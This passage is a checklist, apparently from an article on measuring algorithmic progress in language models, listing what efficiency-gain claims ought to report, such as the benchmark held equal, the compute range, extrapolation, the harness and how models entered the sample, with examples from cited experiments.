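- The quantity held equal, such as loss on a named text or the score on a named set of benchmarks. Patel and Han's results suggest that loss on an old text can miss improvements from better data, and The Pile's poor showing depended on the benchmarks.
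- Whether the claim is about matching an old capability or improving the best methods. One inefficient early model can make the first rate look ten times higher than the second.
- The amount of compute at which the gain applies, and how much of the range is extrapolation. The 22,000-fold gain appears nowhere in the data behind it, and OPT looked more efficient than Llama 2 only where there were no Llama 2 models.
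- The slope that converts scores into compute, with a range. The choice of Llama generation alone moved the yearly estimate from 4 to 20.
- Parameters, training tokens and training compute separately, where they are known. Capability density rises when a developer trains a small model for longer with the same method.
- The total gain from a measurement of all the changes together. Multiplying the gains from data and recipes in Patel and Han's experiment gives 44 instead of about 15.
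- The harness, the amount of reasoning allowed and any training after pretraining. A change of harness outweighed a sixfold difference in model size.
- How the models came to be in the sample. Whitfill's simulation turned a true rate of 45% a year into anything from 16.5% to 93%, depending only on which developers chose to use more text.
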